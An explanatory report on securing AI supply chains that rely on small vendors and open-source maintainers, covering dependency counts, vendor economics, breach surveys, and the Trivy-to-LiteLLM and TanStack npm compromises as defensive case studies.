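# Securing AI supply chains that depend on small vendors: supplier oversight and zero-trust controls

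## What an AI pipeline is built from and who supplies it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use combines software, datasets, trained models, rented computers and the work of people who label data, all supplied by many organisations. These organisations form the AI supply chain. Some are among the largest companies in the world, while others have only a few people, or one, and little money for security. A break-in at any of them can spread to the organisations that run its code, give it access or hand it data. Customers defend themselves mainly through supplier oversight and zero-trust design. Supplier oversight means gathering evidence about how well each supplier protects itself. Zero-trust design means building their own systems to check every request and grant only the access it needs, whoever wrote the software behind it.

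A supplier is any outside party whose code, model, data, service or labour a customer uses, whether or not the customer pays for it. A vendor is a supplier that is a business. The AI pipeline is the series of steps that turns data and code into a trained model and then into a running service, and suppliers contribute at every step.

### A chatbot, from documents to live use

A company might want a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents such as contracts, engineering notes and personnel rules. Its own programmers may write only a small part of the chatbot.

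One program first splits the documents into short passages. A small model, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an index stores these lists so that the chatbot can later find the passages closest in meaning to a question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, and open-source tools exist for all of it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gives LlamaIndex as an example for splitting, sentence-transformers for embedding and FAISS for the index.

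The company also needs examples of good answers to adapt and test the model. If it lacks the staff to write them, it hires a data-labelling firm, whose workers then read some of the company's documents. One such firm can serve many customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records Scale AI preparing or labelling data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Alternatively, the company downloads a public dataset. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, advises finding out who is behind such a dataset. A dataset on a university's website may come from its own researchers or from a third party.

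The next component is the model. Only a small number of organisations train large models from scratch, so the company starts from somebody else's base model. It can send each question over the internet to a provider's model through an application programming interface (API), or it can download a model and run it on computers it controls. *AI Supply Chain*, from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford, treats these as different kinds of exposure. With an API, the company sends the provider passages from its documents along with the questions. With a download, it takes in a very large file whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading it.

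Suppose the company downloads a model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small dataset for a specific task. A common method, LoRA, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works properly only with that exact base model. The training uses PyTorch, an open-source framework, and runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in a cloud provider's data centre.

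Most of this software arrives as packages. A *package* is a bundle of files, usually code, that its maker publishes for others to install. The document splitter is one. SLSA, a specification for software supply-chain security, defines a package as the output of a build, so what a customer installs is one step removed from the source code a reviewer might read. A *registry* is a public site from which people download packages or models. The programmers get the splitter from PyPI, the main registry for Python, and the base model from Hugging Face. A *dependency* is a component that another component needs. The splitter is a *direct dependency* of the chatbot because a programmer chose it by name. The library that the splitter uses to open PDF files is a *transitive dependency* because nobody at the company chose it and it is installed only because the splitter needs it.

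A *build system*, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), automates most of the work of testing, packaging and releasing software. Each time a programmer changes the chatbot, the build system downloads the packages, runs the tests and assembles a container image, a file that bundles the program with nearly everything it needs to run. The image usually starts from a base image that somebody else maintains, such as one from NVIDIA's registry. To do this work, the build system holds *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system. For example, it uses a key to place the finished image in the company's cloud account. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one build system may hold credentials to package registries, model registries, container registries and the live servers all at once.

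In live use, an employee's question passes through a model gateway, a program that routes requests to one or more models and keeps the API keys for them. The chatbot fetches the relevant passages, the model writes an answer, and a filter checks it. Many such products also give the model tools. The model produces a structured request, and a connector turns it into a call to a calendar or a ticketing system. Connectors often use *delegated access*, which is a user's permission for one service to act on their account at another. Users commonly grant it through an OAuth token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. An employee who clicks "allow" so that the chatbot can search their cloud storage has delegated access to whoever operates the connector. The logs of all this activity then become material for the next round of fine-tuning.

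A *supply-chain compromise* is an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier they already trust. For example, an attacker could add malicious code to a new release of the gateway, and the chatbot's next build would install it as a routine update. Early in 2026, attackers did much the same to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package, and the altered release stole cloud credentials from the systems that ran it.

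### Five kinds of component

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) sorts these parts into five components. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published it on 6 March 2026 as joint guidance from government security agencies in eight countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It revises an earlier Australian publication. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a log of the changes, the partners added advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on checking that models perform as expected.

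| Component | What the agencies include | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI data | Training datasets and knowledge bases, whether the organisation collects or acquires them | Internal documents, example answers, any public dataset |
| Machine learning models | Trained models and the files that package them | Base model, adapter, embedding model |
| AI software | Development frameworks, libraries and other software across the life cycle | PyTorch, the splitter, the gateway and all their dependencies |
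| AI infrastructure and hardware | GPUs and other accelerators, with their drivers and firmware | Rented GPU servers |
| Third-party services | Anything from cloud data hosting to an outside firm that builds and runs the whole system | Cloud account, model API, labelling firm |

The rows overlap. A base model that the company reaches through an API is both a model and a third-party service, and one cloud provider may fill three rows. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) uses a similar division into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and states that one organisation may hold several roles and several organisations may share one. A list of components therefore cannot replace a list of suppliers, and the agencies want both. They hold that effective risk management requires "full visibility" of the system and its supply chain. They ask organisations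 to identify suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors, and to require a bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a product.

### How much software comes along

The software row alone can be enormous. Cesarano and Monperrus measured it on a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together could run an AI system from end to end. To choose the projects, they listed the jobs such a system must do, such as storing vectors or scheduling training runs, and had a large language model propose candidates for each job, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version.

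For each of the 48 projects, Cesarano and Monperrus used the package manager of its programming language to trace its dependencies. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the chains to their ends gives 11,508 packages. They describe the 11,508 as transitive packages in one place and as the transitive closure in another. A transitive closure normally includes direct dependencies, so it is safer not to add the two figures together. The projects' own code comes to 82.6 million lines, excluding comments and blank lines. The packages behind them add 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of roughly 392 million. The shared layer of containers, build systems, logging and monitoring, which has little to do with AI as such, accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines.

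This stack is a composite. No single product need contain all of it, and the company's chatbot would use a fraction. A better guide to a single service is the estimate in GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) of hundreds or even thousands of transitive dependencies. Linux Foundation Europe's *The Rising Threat of Software Supply Chain Attacks* gives a small example, a newly installed JavaScript application with 12 direct dependencies and 345 packages in total.

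In other respects the KTH figures are too low. Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ components, and they could not capture dependencies used only at runtime, such as GPU drivers and the Linux kernel. The count also excludes datasets, model weights and hosted services because they are not packages.

A package count has a larger gap for security because it treats all packages alike. The same Linux Foundation Europe article mentions left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that adds spaces to the start of a line of text. It counts as one package, and so does a gateway that holds the keys to every model account a company has. The figure of 11,508 doesn't show which packages run beside credentials or customer data, or who maintains them. It doesn't show the number of maintainers either, since a programmer may maintain a hundred packages or be one of a hundred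 maintaining a single package.

Models and datasets are harder to count than libraries. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to trace the parts of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Libraries were relatively easy to trace because developers list them in a file that the installer reads. But only 2,008 of the applications, about half, named the model they used, and only 308 mentioned a dataset. To find more datasets, the team had a language model read the descriptions of the underlying models, then checked its answers by hand. They identified 2,406 datasets this way, though the method can find only those that uploaders mentioned. Models can also depend on other models, much as packages have transitive dependencies. In this collection 42.8% of models do, typically because someone fine-tuned one from another.

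Ma and colleagues also counted libraries, and found 6,089 that developers named directly and only 2,773 more that those brought in, the reverse of the KTH pattern. Part of the difference may be that they sampled applications on a public hosting site, while the KTH team chose production infrastructure, and that they counted each version of a library separately. The ratio of chosen to unchosen code depends heavily on what is counted and how, so the KTH figure of nearly four to one should not be applied to other systems.

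### Who stands behind the parts

Cen and colleagues map the supply chain by organisation instead of by code. They collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations, such as who sells to whom, who invests in whom and who licenses what. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. Chip firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC are far upstream, followed by cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, data and labelling firms, and developers of base models, with firms that sell tools and evaluations around them. When the team checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct on every point, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status.

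The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the recorded ties in the network. Hardware and computing power are the most concentrated part and data the least, so a customer has more labelling firms than chip makers to choose from and vet.

The map covers small suppliers least well, though. Cen and colleagues started their searches from 36 large model providers, and the data include a tie only if somebody wrote about it. For most of their analysis they also drop any organisation that appears fewer than three times, leaving 4,520. When the company's programmers install the document splitter from PyPI, they sign no contract and issue no press release, so the splitter's maintainer is unlikely to appear.

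Customers themselves may not see much further. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford centre GCSCC, draws on a questionnaire that 18 people from 13 organisations filled in before a workshop in September 2025. Fourteen of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. The organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group, BAE Systems and GCSCC itself, and the sample is too small and unrepresentative to give a rate for business in general. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably know more than most about their suppliers, though they may also be quicker to admit a gap.

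Plexal and GCSCC divide the supply chain into five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; an "AI core" of data, algorithm and model; deployment; and integration with users and other software. They identify eleven "grey zones" across these layers where control or accountability is unclear. The chatbot involves at least five of them: outsourced labelling, build tools that automatically fetch packages from public registries, open-source packages with no formal oversight, a base model with little information about its training data, and third-party plug-ins that let a model take actions. Another grey zone is staff use of AI tools without approval.

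They attribute part of the problem to bundling. If the company had bought its chatbot complete from one vendor, it would have signed one contract, but the datasets, libraries and cloud accounts behind the product would still exist in someone else's pipeline. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins et al., 2025) similarly describes how firms at the end of the chain depend on model and infrastructure providers, while users, paying or not, often see little of what lies upstream.

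## What counts as a small vendor, and why size matters for security

"Small" can describe at least four things about a supplier: how many people work there, how much revenue it earns, how many customers depend on it, and how much security work it can afford. A supplier is often small by one of these measures but not by another, as some of the chatbot's possible suppliers show.

The document splitter needs a library to open PDF files. Suppose one volunteer maintains that library, earns nothing from it, and can work on its security only in spare evenings. Millions of computers may still run the code, because many other packages depend on it. The model gateway may come from a start-up of a few people, as LiteLLM did. Such a start-up can have modest revenue while its software holds the API keys to every model account its customers own. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data from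 hired experts, is harder to classify. It was about three years old in 2026, and investors valued it at $10 billion. It has far fewer customers than a popular library has users, and a young firm can raise money much faster than it can build a security team.

A *small vendor* is a supplier with few staff and little money for security, however widely its product is used. The gateway start-up fits this definition. The volunteer sells nothing and so isn't strictly a vendor, but is included because users of the volunteer's work face the same problem. Mercor does not fit, however good or bad its security is, because it can afford to spend more on it. The definition leaves out the number of customers because that measures importance, which varies independently of size. A ten-person company might draw the chatbot's icon or run its gateway. A customer that ranks suppliers by contract value will miss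 the volunteer, who has no contract.

Published statistics rarely use this definition, and their size thresholds differ. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) classes firms with 250 or more employees as large. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) groups organisations by revenue in some places and by headcount in others, where employers of up to 1,000 people are small. *Regional Risk & Resilience*, from the insurer Beazley, sets the line at annual revenue of 100 million pounds, dollars or euros. A data-labelling firm with 300 staff and revenue of $150 million would therefore be large by the UK government's and Beazley's thresholds but small by the Forum's headcount threshold.

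### Are most AI suppliers small?

Most AI firms are small, at least in Britain. For a UK government study, the consultancy Perspective Economics and its partners searched company websites, business databases and other records for firms that build AI products, provide AI services or run AI infrastructure, leaving out those that only use AI. They found 5,862 firms, of which 4,114 (70%) had fewer than ten staff, 896 (15%) had 10 to 49, and 320 (5%) were large. AI firms are still a little bigger than British businesses in general, 81% of which have fewer than ten staff.

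Those figures describe the firms that exist, which may differ from the suppliers a given customer uses. The study also covers only one country, and 44% of its firms sell AI as one of several lines of business. It does not include volunteer maintainers, and the KTH package count does not show how many there are.

Measuring by money gives nearly the opposite answer. Companies whose main business is AI earned £4.9 billion of the sector's £23.9 billion revenue in 2024, and more diversified firms earned the rest. Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most to estimated revenue and employment in absolute terms. Investment is similarly concentrated. London Loves Business' *Britain's AI investment boom is creating winners* (2026) reports that, in the government's next study, dedicated AI companies raised £6.3 billion in 2025, with NScale and Isomorphic Labs raising almost half of it. In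 the same study, 61% of surveyed firms called access to equity investment a significant obstacle, which leaves little money for work that customers do not ask for.

The small suppliers also depend on the large ones. Some of the firms that Perspective Economics interviewed worried about relying on foreign cloud services and language models, and the map by Cen and colleagues shows that hardware and computing power are the most concentrated part of the chain. A mistake at that level affects everyone who depends on it. The World Economic Forum recounts how a misconfiguration at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of organisations in October 2025, with no attacker involved. A company that builds a chatbot is therefore likely to have many small suppliers and a few very large ones, and it has to plan for failures at both.

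### Why small suppliers spend too little on security

The case for expecting weaker security from small vendors rests on three premises, and only one of them is really about size.

Security has large fixed costs. Suppose a basic programme costs $300,000 a year for an experienced engineer, an outside audit and some monitoring software. That is 30% of revenue for a supplier with $1 million in sales, and 0.015% for one with $2 billion. The larger firm spends more because it has more to protect, but its relative burden is still much lighter as long as it needs far less than $600 million, which is 30% of its revenue. Consistent with this, 46% of small organisations in the World Economic Forum survey reported a lack of cybersecurity expertise, compared with 29% of large ones.

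Buyers also have trouble seeing how secure a product is. Two gateways may offer the same features, but buyers can't see that one company guards its release credentials and the other keeps them in a shared file. Buyers then choose on price and convenience, and the careful company cannot recover its costs by charging more. Economists call this a market for lemons. The World Economic Forum reports that buyers may still put cost and efficiency ahead of security. Large suppliers face the same problem, but they have reputations to lose and can pay for audits that let buyers see some of their security work.

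The last premise is that much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gateway start-up has a 1% chance each year of a compromise that would cost it $2 million and its customers $100 million in total. The $300,000 programme would halve that chance. This is worth $10,000 a year to the start-up (half a percentage point of $2 million), so it declines. It is worth $500,000 a year to the customers, who would gain by paying for it together, but none of them has a reason to pay alone. The start-up might owe them compensation, but it cannot pay more than it has.

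Losses from cyberattacks can spread from suppliers to their customers and from customers to their suppliers. When attackers stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, the carmaker bore £196 million in cyber-related costs, according to the World Economic Forum, while the estimated loss to the wider British economy was £1.9 billion. More than 5,000 of the carmaker's suppliers were among those affected.

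A small firm has less to defend, so the $300,000 figure may be too high for some. A ten-person company has ten laptops and perhaps one cloud account, which a competent engineer can secure in weeks. But a firm's size matters less to its risk, because attackers target a gateway for its customers' keys. Being obscure doesn't help much either. A passage quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) describes many attacks as opportunistic, and attributes them less to the victims' industry or revenue than to stolen credentials (38%) or unpatched devices at the edge of the network (29%).

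Small size matters less for security when a firm can rely on a large platform, but the firm must still configure its own accounts. A start-up that rents servers from a major cloud provider gets guarded buildings and professionally maintained hardware that it could never afford itself. For many small firms, this is probably the largest single security improvement available. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests that suppliers often neglect account configuration. Only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, on their cloud accounts. Half of these faults were fixed within a month, but it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. The figures cover third parties of all sizes, so they do not show whether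 small firms do worse.

### What 200 suppliers add up to

Even if each supplier is fairly safe, having many of them raises the chance that something goes wrong somewhere. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a supplier suffers a compromise and *n* the number of suppliers. One supplier gets through the year unharmed with probability 1 − *p*. If the suppliers' fates are independent, all of them get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one suffers a compromise is

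1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 200 suppliers independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 50 suppliers, it is about 39%. Cutting the list from 200 to 100 lowers the chance from 87% to 63%, as does halving each supplier's risk while keeping all 200. The 1% is an assumption for this example, and nobody has measured the rate for AI suppliers.

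Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppliers share packages, build tools and cloud providers, so one event can compromise many at once. If all 200 depend on a single component and are compromised only when it is, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1%, but all 200 are then compromised together. If they fall into ten groups of 20 that are each compromised together, the chance is just under 10%. The expected number of compromised suppliers is two a year in both cases, as it is when suppliers are independent, because expected values add whether or not the events are linked. Shared dependence therefore makes years with a compromise less common, but many more suppliers are affected in those years. The calculation can also understate the risk, because an estimate of *p* from quiet years will be too low if attackers use credentials from one supplier to get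 into the next.

The 87% also doesn't measure harm. It counts the firm that drew the icon and the firm that runs the gateway equally, and it includes compromises that a supplier caught before any customer installed anything. To estimate expected harm, a company would multiply each supplier's chance of compromise by the damage that would follow, and add the results. Suppose a compromise of the gateway supplier would cause $20 million of damage, and a compromise of any of the other 199 would cause $10,000. If each has a 1% chance of compromise a year, the 199 contribute $19,900 to the expected yearly loss and the gateway supplier contributes $200,000. The gateway supplier accounts for about 91% of the total, and dropping a hundred of the others would barely change it. Unlike the 87%, this sum stays correct when suppliers tend to be compromised together, but it doesn't show how bad the worst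 year could be.

### What surveys and breach records show about small firms

The World Economic Forum reports that small organisations, by revenue, are twice as likely as large ones to have insufficient cyber resilience. It surveyed 804 qualified participants in 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. Participants judged their own organisations, and small firms with a head of security are already unusual, since many have nobody in that post.

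Beazley surveyed 3,500 executives in seven countries and got a different result, with "remarkably similar" levels of concern and perceived resilience at small and large firms. Both results can be right, because Beazley merged the answers "very prepared" and "moderately prepared" into one figure. That can hide a difference among the least prepared firms, the group the Forum's comparison focuses on. An executive without a security team may also have little basis for judging how well prepared the firm is. The Forum's figure is somewhat better evidence here, though both surveys measure confidence rather than actual resilience.

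Questions about specific practices are more useful, and the British government asks them every year. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, draws on interviews between August and December 2025. The accountancy body ICAEW summarises the results in *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*. Only about 30% of businesses and charities had assessed their cyber risks, and 25% of businesses had a formal plan for responding to an incident. Fifteen per cent of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further up the chain.

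These figures cover businesses of all sizes, but about four in five British employers have fewer than ten staff, so the figures probably mostly reflect very small firms. In the previous edition, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), 48% of small businesses (officially, those with 10 to 49 staff) had carried out a risk assessment, up from 41% a year earlier. The editions are a year apart, but the gap between 30% and 48% suggests that capacity may fall most steeply below ten employees, where most British AI firms are.

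Breach records, unlike the surveys, show that small vendors have supplier problems of their own. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. A third party was involved in 48% of them, up 60% from the year before. Among the 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, the share was 55%. The company with the chatbot is therefore also exposed to suppliers it has never heard of.

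Verizon's figures do not show that small firms are breached at a higher rate, because they are not divided by the number of firms, and most firms are small. They also do not show whether the third party behind a breach was small. Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes affect comparisons between industries, and the same caution applies to comparisons by firm size.

### Cheaper attacks and a longer repair queue

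Small firms have had some protection because a skilled intruder's time is expensive and a minor supplier is seldom worth it. An AI agent that attempts break-ins without human help would weaken that protection. If each attempt cost an attacker $150 in computing, an invented figure, attempts on all 200 suppliers in the earlier calculation would cost $30,000, a tenth of one supplier's $300,000 security programme.

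Many of those attempts would fail, and a bank with staff watching its network might stop one halfway, but a five-person firm has no one watching its systems overnight. Because each attempt costs so little, an attacker would not need every target to be valuable.

In the period Verizon studied, which ended in November 2025, criminals mostly used AI for familiar methods. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used uncommon techniques. But Verizon notes early signs in 2026 that AI is playing a growing part in finding and exploiting flaws.

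AI also finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a model called Mythos to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had patched 97 to its knowledge, according to dashboard text quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it had made 5,087 reports to 680 projects, with 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still open grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

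The security firm VulnCheck reads the same data more harshly. It counted only 217 findings that the public ledger marks as fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair to maintainers, because most of those findings are candidates that Anthropic has not reported to anyone. Anthropic's count of 629 is the better measure of repairs, since it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the numbers, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism, rejects part, and notes that the totals leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make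 in their own products.

VulnCheck's stronger complaint is that maintainers are left to do much of the checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% as real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, nearly two thirds, straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read 34 such reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. A company can run more copies of a model to find more bugs, but the volunteer behind the PDF library still has to reproduce each one, decide whether it matters, and make a change that does not break other people's programs. AI can help with the fix, but the maintainer is still responsible for the release.

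The backlog has done little visible damage so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited. But other models can find the same flaws, and Verizon now ranks exploiting vulnerabilities as the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches. Customers are also slow to apply fixes. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. When the volunteer does publish a repaired PDF library, many of the products that contain it will keep running the old version for weeks.

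## Compromised software: how one stolen credential spreads

Installing every update at once has a risk of its own, because an attacker may have altered the newest release.

Installing a package means trusting its maintainers to write honest code and keep control of their publishing accounts. It also means trusting the tools they use and the people behind those tools, since any of them can change what ends up in the package. This is called *transitive trust*. For example, if the chatbot company trusts the maker of its gateway, and that maker trusts a scanning tool, the company's safety depends on the tool even if none of its staff have heard of it.

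Transitive trust extends beyond transitive dependencies. The library that opens PDF files is installed on the company's machines along with the document splitter, so a programmer can find it in a list of packages. The gateway maker's scanning tool runs on someone else's build system before the release and is never installed on the company's machines, so a list of the chatbot's packages will not include it.

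### What installed code can reach

Installing a package often runs code as well as copying files. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a maintainer can include a script that runs during installation. Honest maintainers use these scripts for tasks such as adapting the code to the user's type of computer. The script normally has the same rights as the person installing the package. Even if the package is never used, the script can read whatever that person can read, which on a programmer's laptop may include cloud keys, database passwords and the token for GitHub, where many software projects keep and build their code.

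Build systems are worse places for hostile code to run because they install packages many times a day with nobody watching, and their credentials are always available to it. If a build system also publishes releases, the code can steal the publishing key, and the attacker can then send an altered release to the organisation's customers. The attack can spread again through any of those customers that publish software.

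### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free, open-source scanner, maintained by the security company Aqua Security, that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM, the gateway package, ran Trivy in its build system. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP got into Trivy and, through it, into LiteLLM. The timeline below draws on Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and an analysis by the security firm Snyk, *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

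| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and take a privileged token |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the break-in and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers alter Trivy's add-ons for build systems and soon release a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 |
| 19 March, 20:38 | Trivy's team identifies the attack and removes the malicious files |
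| 22 March, about 16:00 | The attackers, who still have access, publish two more malicious copies of Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 and 10:52 | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8 on PyPI |
| 24 March, 11:48 | A user reports the problem publicly |
| 24 March, about 13:38 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, by Snyk's account |
| 24 March, 15:27 | The two versions disappear from PyPI for good |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases a clean version, 1.83.0 |

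Trivy's team nearly shut the attackers out on 1 March, but it missed some credentials, which the attackers used to get back in. Most build systems that used the main Trivy add-on requested it by version label. On GitHub, whoever controls a project can move a label to different code, and the attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels to altered code. Build systems then fetched that code even though nobody had changed their settings. The scan still ran and printed its usual results, while the added code stole whatever credentials it could find on the machine.

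As far as Aqua Security can tell, the compromise did not affect its paid product. The company builds that product on separate systems with separate credentials, and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

LiteLLM had no such separation. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind it, blame three weaknesses in their build system. All its steps shared one environment, so a tool in one step could read what another step needed. That environment held long-lived keys for publishing releases to PyPI and elsewhere, which put them within reach of Trivy, a scanner that only needs to read code. Trivy was also not fixed to a particular version, so the build system could take a new one without anybody deciding to.

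The accounts differ on where and when the theft happened. Snyk puts it in a GitHub build on 24 March, but Dholakia and Jaff, who should know which service LiteLLM used, write that everything ran on CircleCI, another build service. Snyk's date is also doubtful, because Aqua Security had withdrawn the malicious program on 19 March and the further copies appeared on 22 March. The attackers may have held LiteLLM's key for days before using it, which is possible with a long-lived key.

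Both malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 did this when a program loaded the gateway, while version 1.82.8 did it whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware partly by luck. He was testing a plug-in for Cursor, an AI code editor, and the plug-in brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A mistake in the malware made it keep launching copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory, and McMahon looked for the cause. After he reported the malware publicly, 73 hijacked accounts posted 88 comments in 102 seconds to bury the report, and the attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it.

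The attack put at risk anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI that day without naming an exact version, including people whose other software installed it as a dependency. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service, anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or users of the official container image, which fixes the version of each dependency. Snyk lists ten open-source projects, including MLflow and CrewAI, that acted the same day to block the two compromised versions. The chatbot company's exposure would have depended on whether it ran a build in those hours and whether its dependency file named an exact version.

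LiteLLM replaced its keys and its maintainers' accounts and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. It stopped publishing new versions until it released 1.83.0 from a rebuilt build system with isolated stages. Dholakia and Jaff described the repairs in a post that also advertised a job for a security engineer. Mercor, the training-data firm, has linked a loss of its data to the incident.

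### How long, and how many

LiteLLM and Snyk both report that the malicious versions appeared on PyPI at 10:39, but LiteLLM says they stayed up for about 40 minutes and Snyk says about three hours. LiteLLM's figure would mean they were gone by about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon's public report. PyPI could have acted on an earlier private warning, but Snyk's figure fits the order of events better. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. A customer deciding which machines to examine should use the 16:00 cutoff, since checking a few extra machines takes little effort.

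Estimates of how many organisations the attack reached are looser. The security firm CloudSEK counts more than 2,500 organisations as exposed, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco, and 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026). CloudSEK stresses that exposure does not prove compromise. An organisation might have had a pipeline that could have fetched the bad version, installed that version, or lost credentials that an attacker later used, and only the last is a breach in the ordinary sense.

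Download counts give a rough check on CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, counting every version. Spread evenly, that is about 94,000 in LiteLLM's 40-minute window and 425,000 in Snyk's three-hour window. CloudSEK's figure is more than four times the first number and slightly more than the second. Companies often keep local copies of packages, so one download can serve many pipelines, and CloudSEK may also be counting exposure from the wider campaign. It is safer to read 434,000 as an upper limit on possible victims than as an estimate of actual ones.

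A cloud key stolen in March works until its owner revokes it, even after LiteLLM is deleted. An attacker who logs in with it looks like an ordinary user. An attack on a customer can therefore begin months after the package is gone.

### Packages that spread themselves

The attackers took five days to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can make a similar move in hours. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) traces the best-known family, Shai-Hulud, to September 2025. Once on a machine, the worm steals any npm publishing credential it finds, looks up every package that credential can publish, and republishes each one with a copy of itself inside.

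On 11 May 2026 a new wave began with TanStack, a popular set of open-source packages for building web applications. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. They stole no long-lived key, and TanStack's release process obtained a fresh, short-lived credential from npm each time it ran, an arrangement known as trusted publishing. The day before, the attackers had submitted a harmless-looking change that let them plant code the release process would later reuse. When maintainers merged unrelated work, the planted code ran and published the packages as TanStack's own. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes but TanStack's internal monitoring did not. TanStack concedes that the attack might have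 lasted far longer if the malware had not broken some tests.

The worm reached two OpenAI employees' computers and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories that those employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company saw no sign that anyone had reached customer data or altered its products. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI application is genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution, and Mac users had to update their applications by 12 June. The company was already introducing settings that refuse very new packages, but the two computers did not have them yet.

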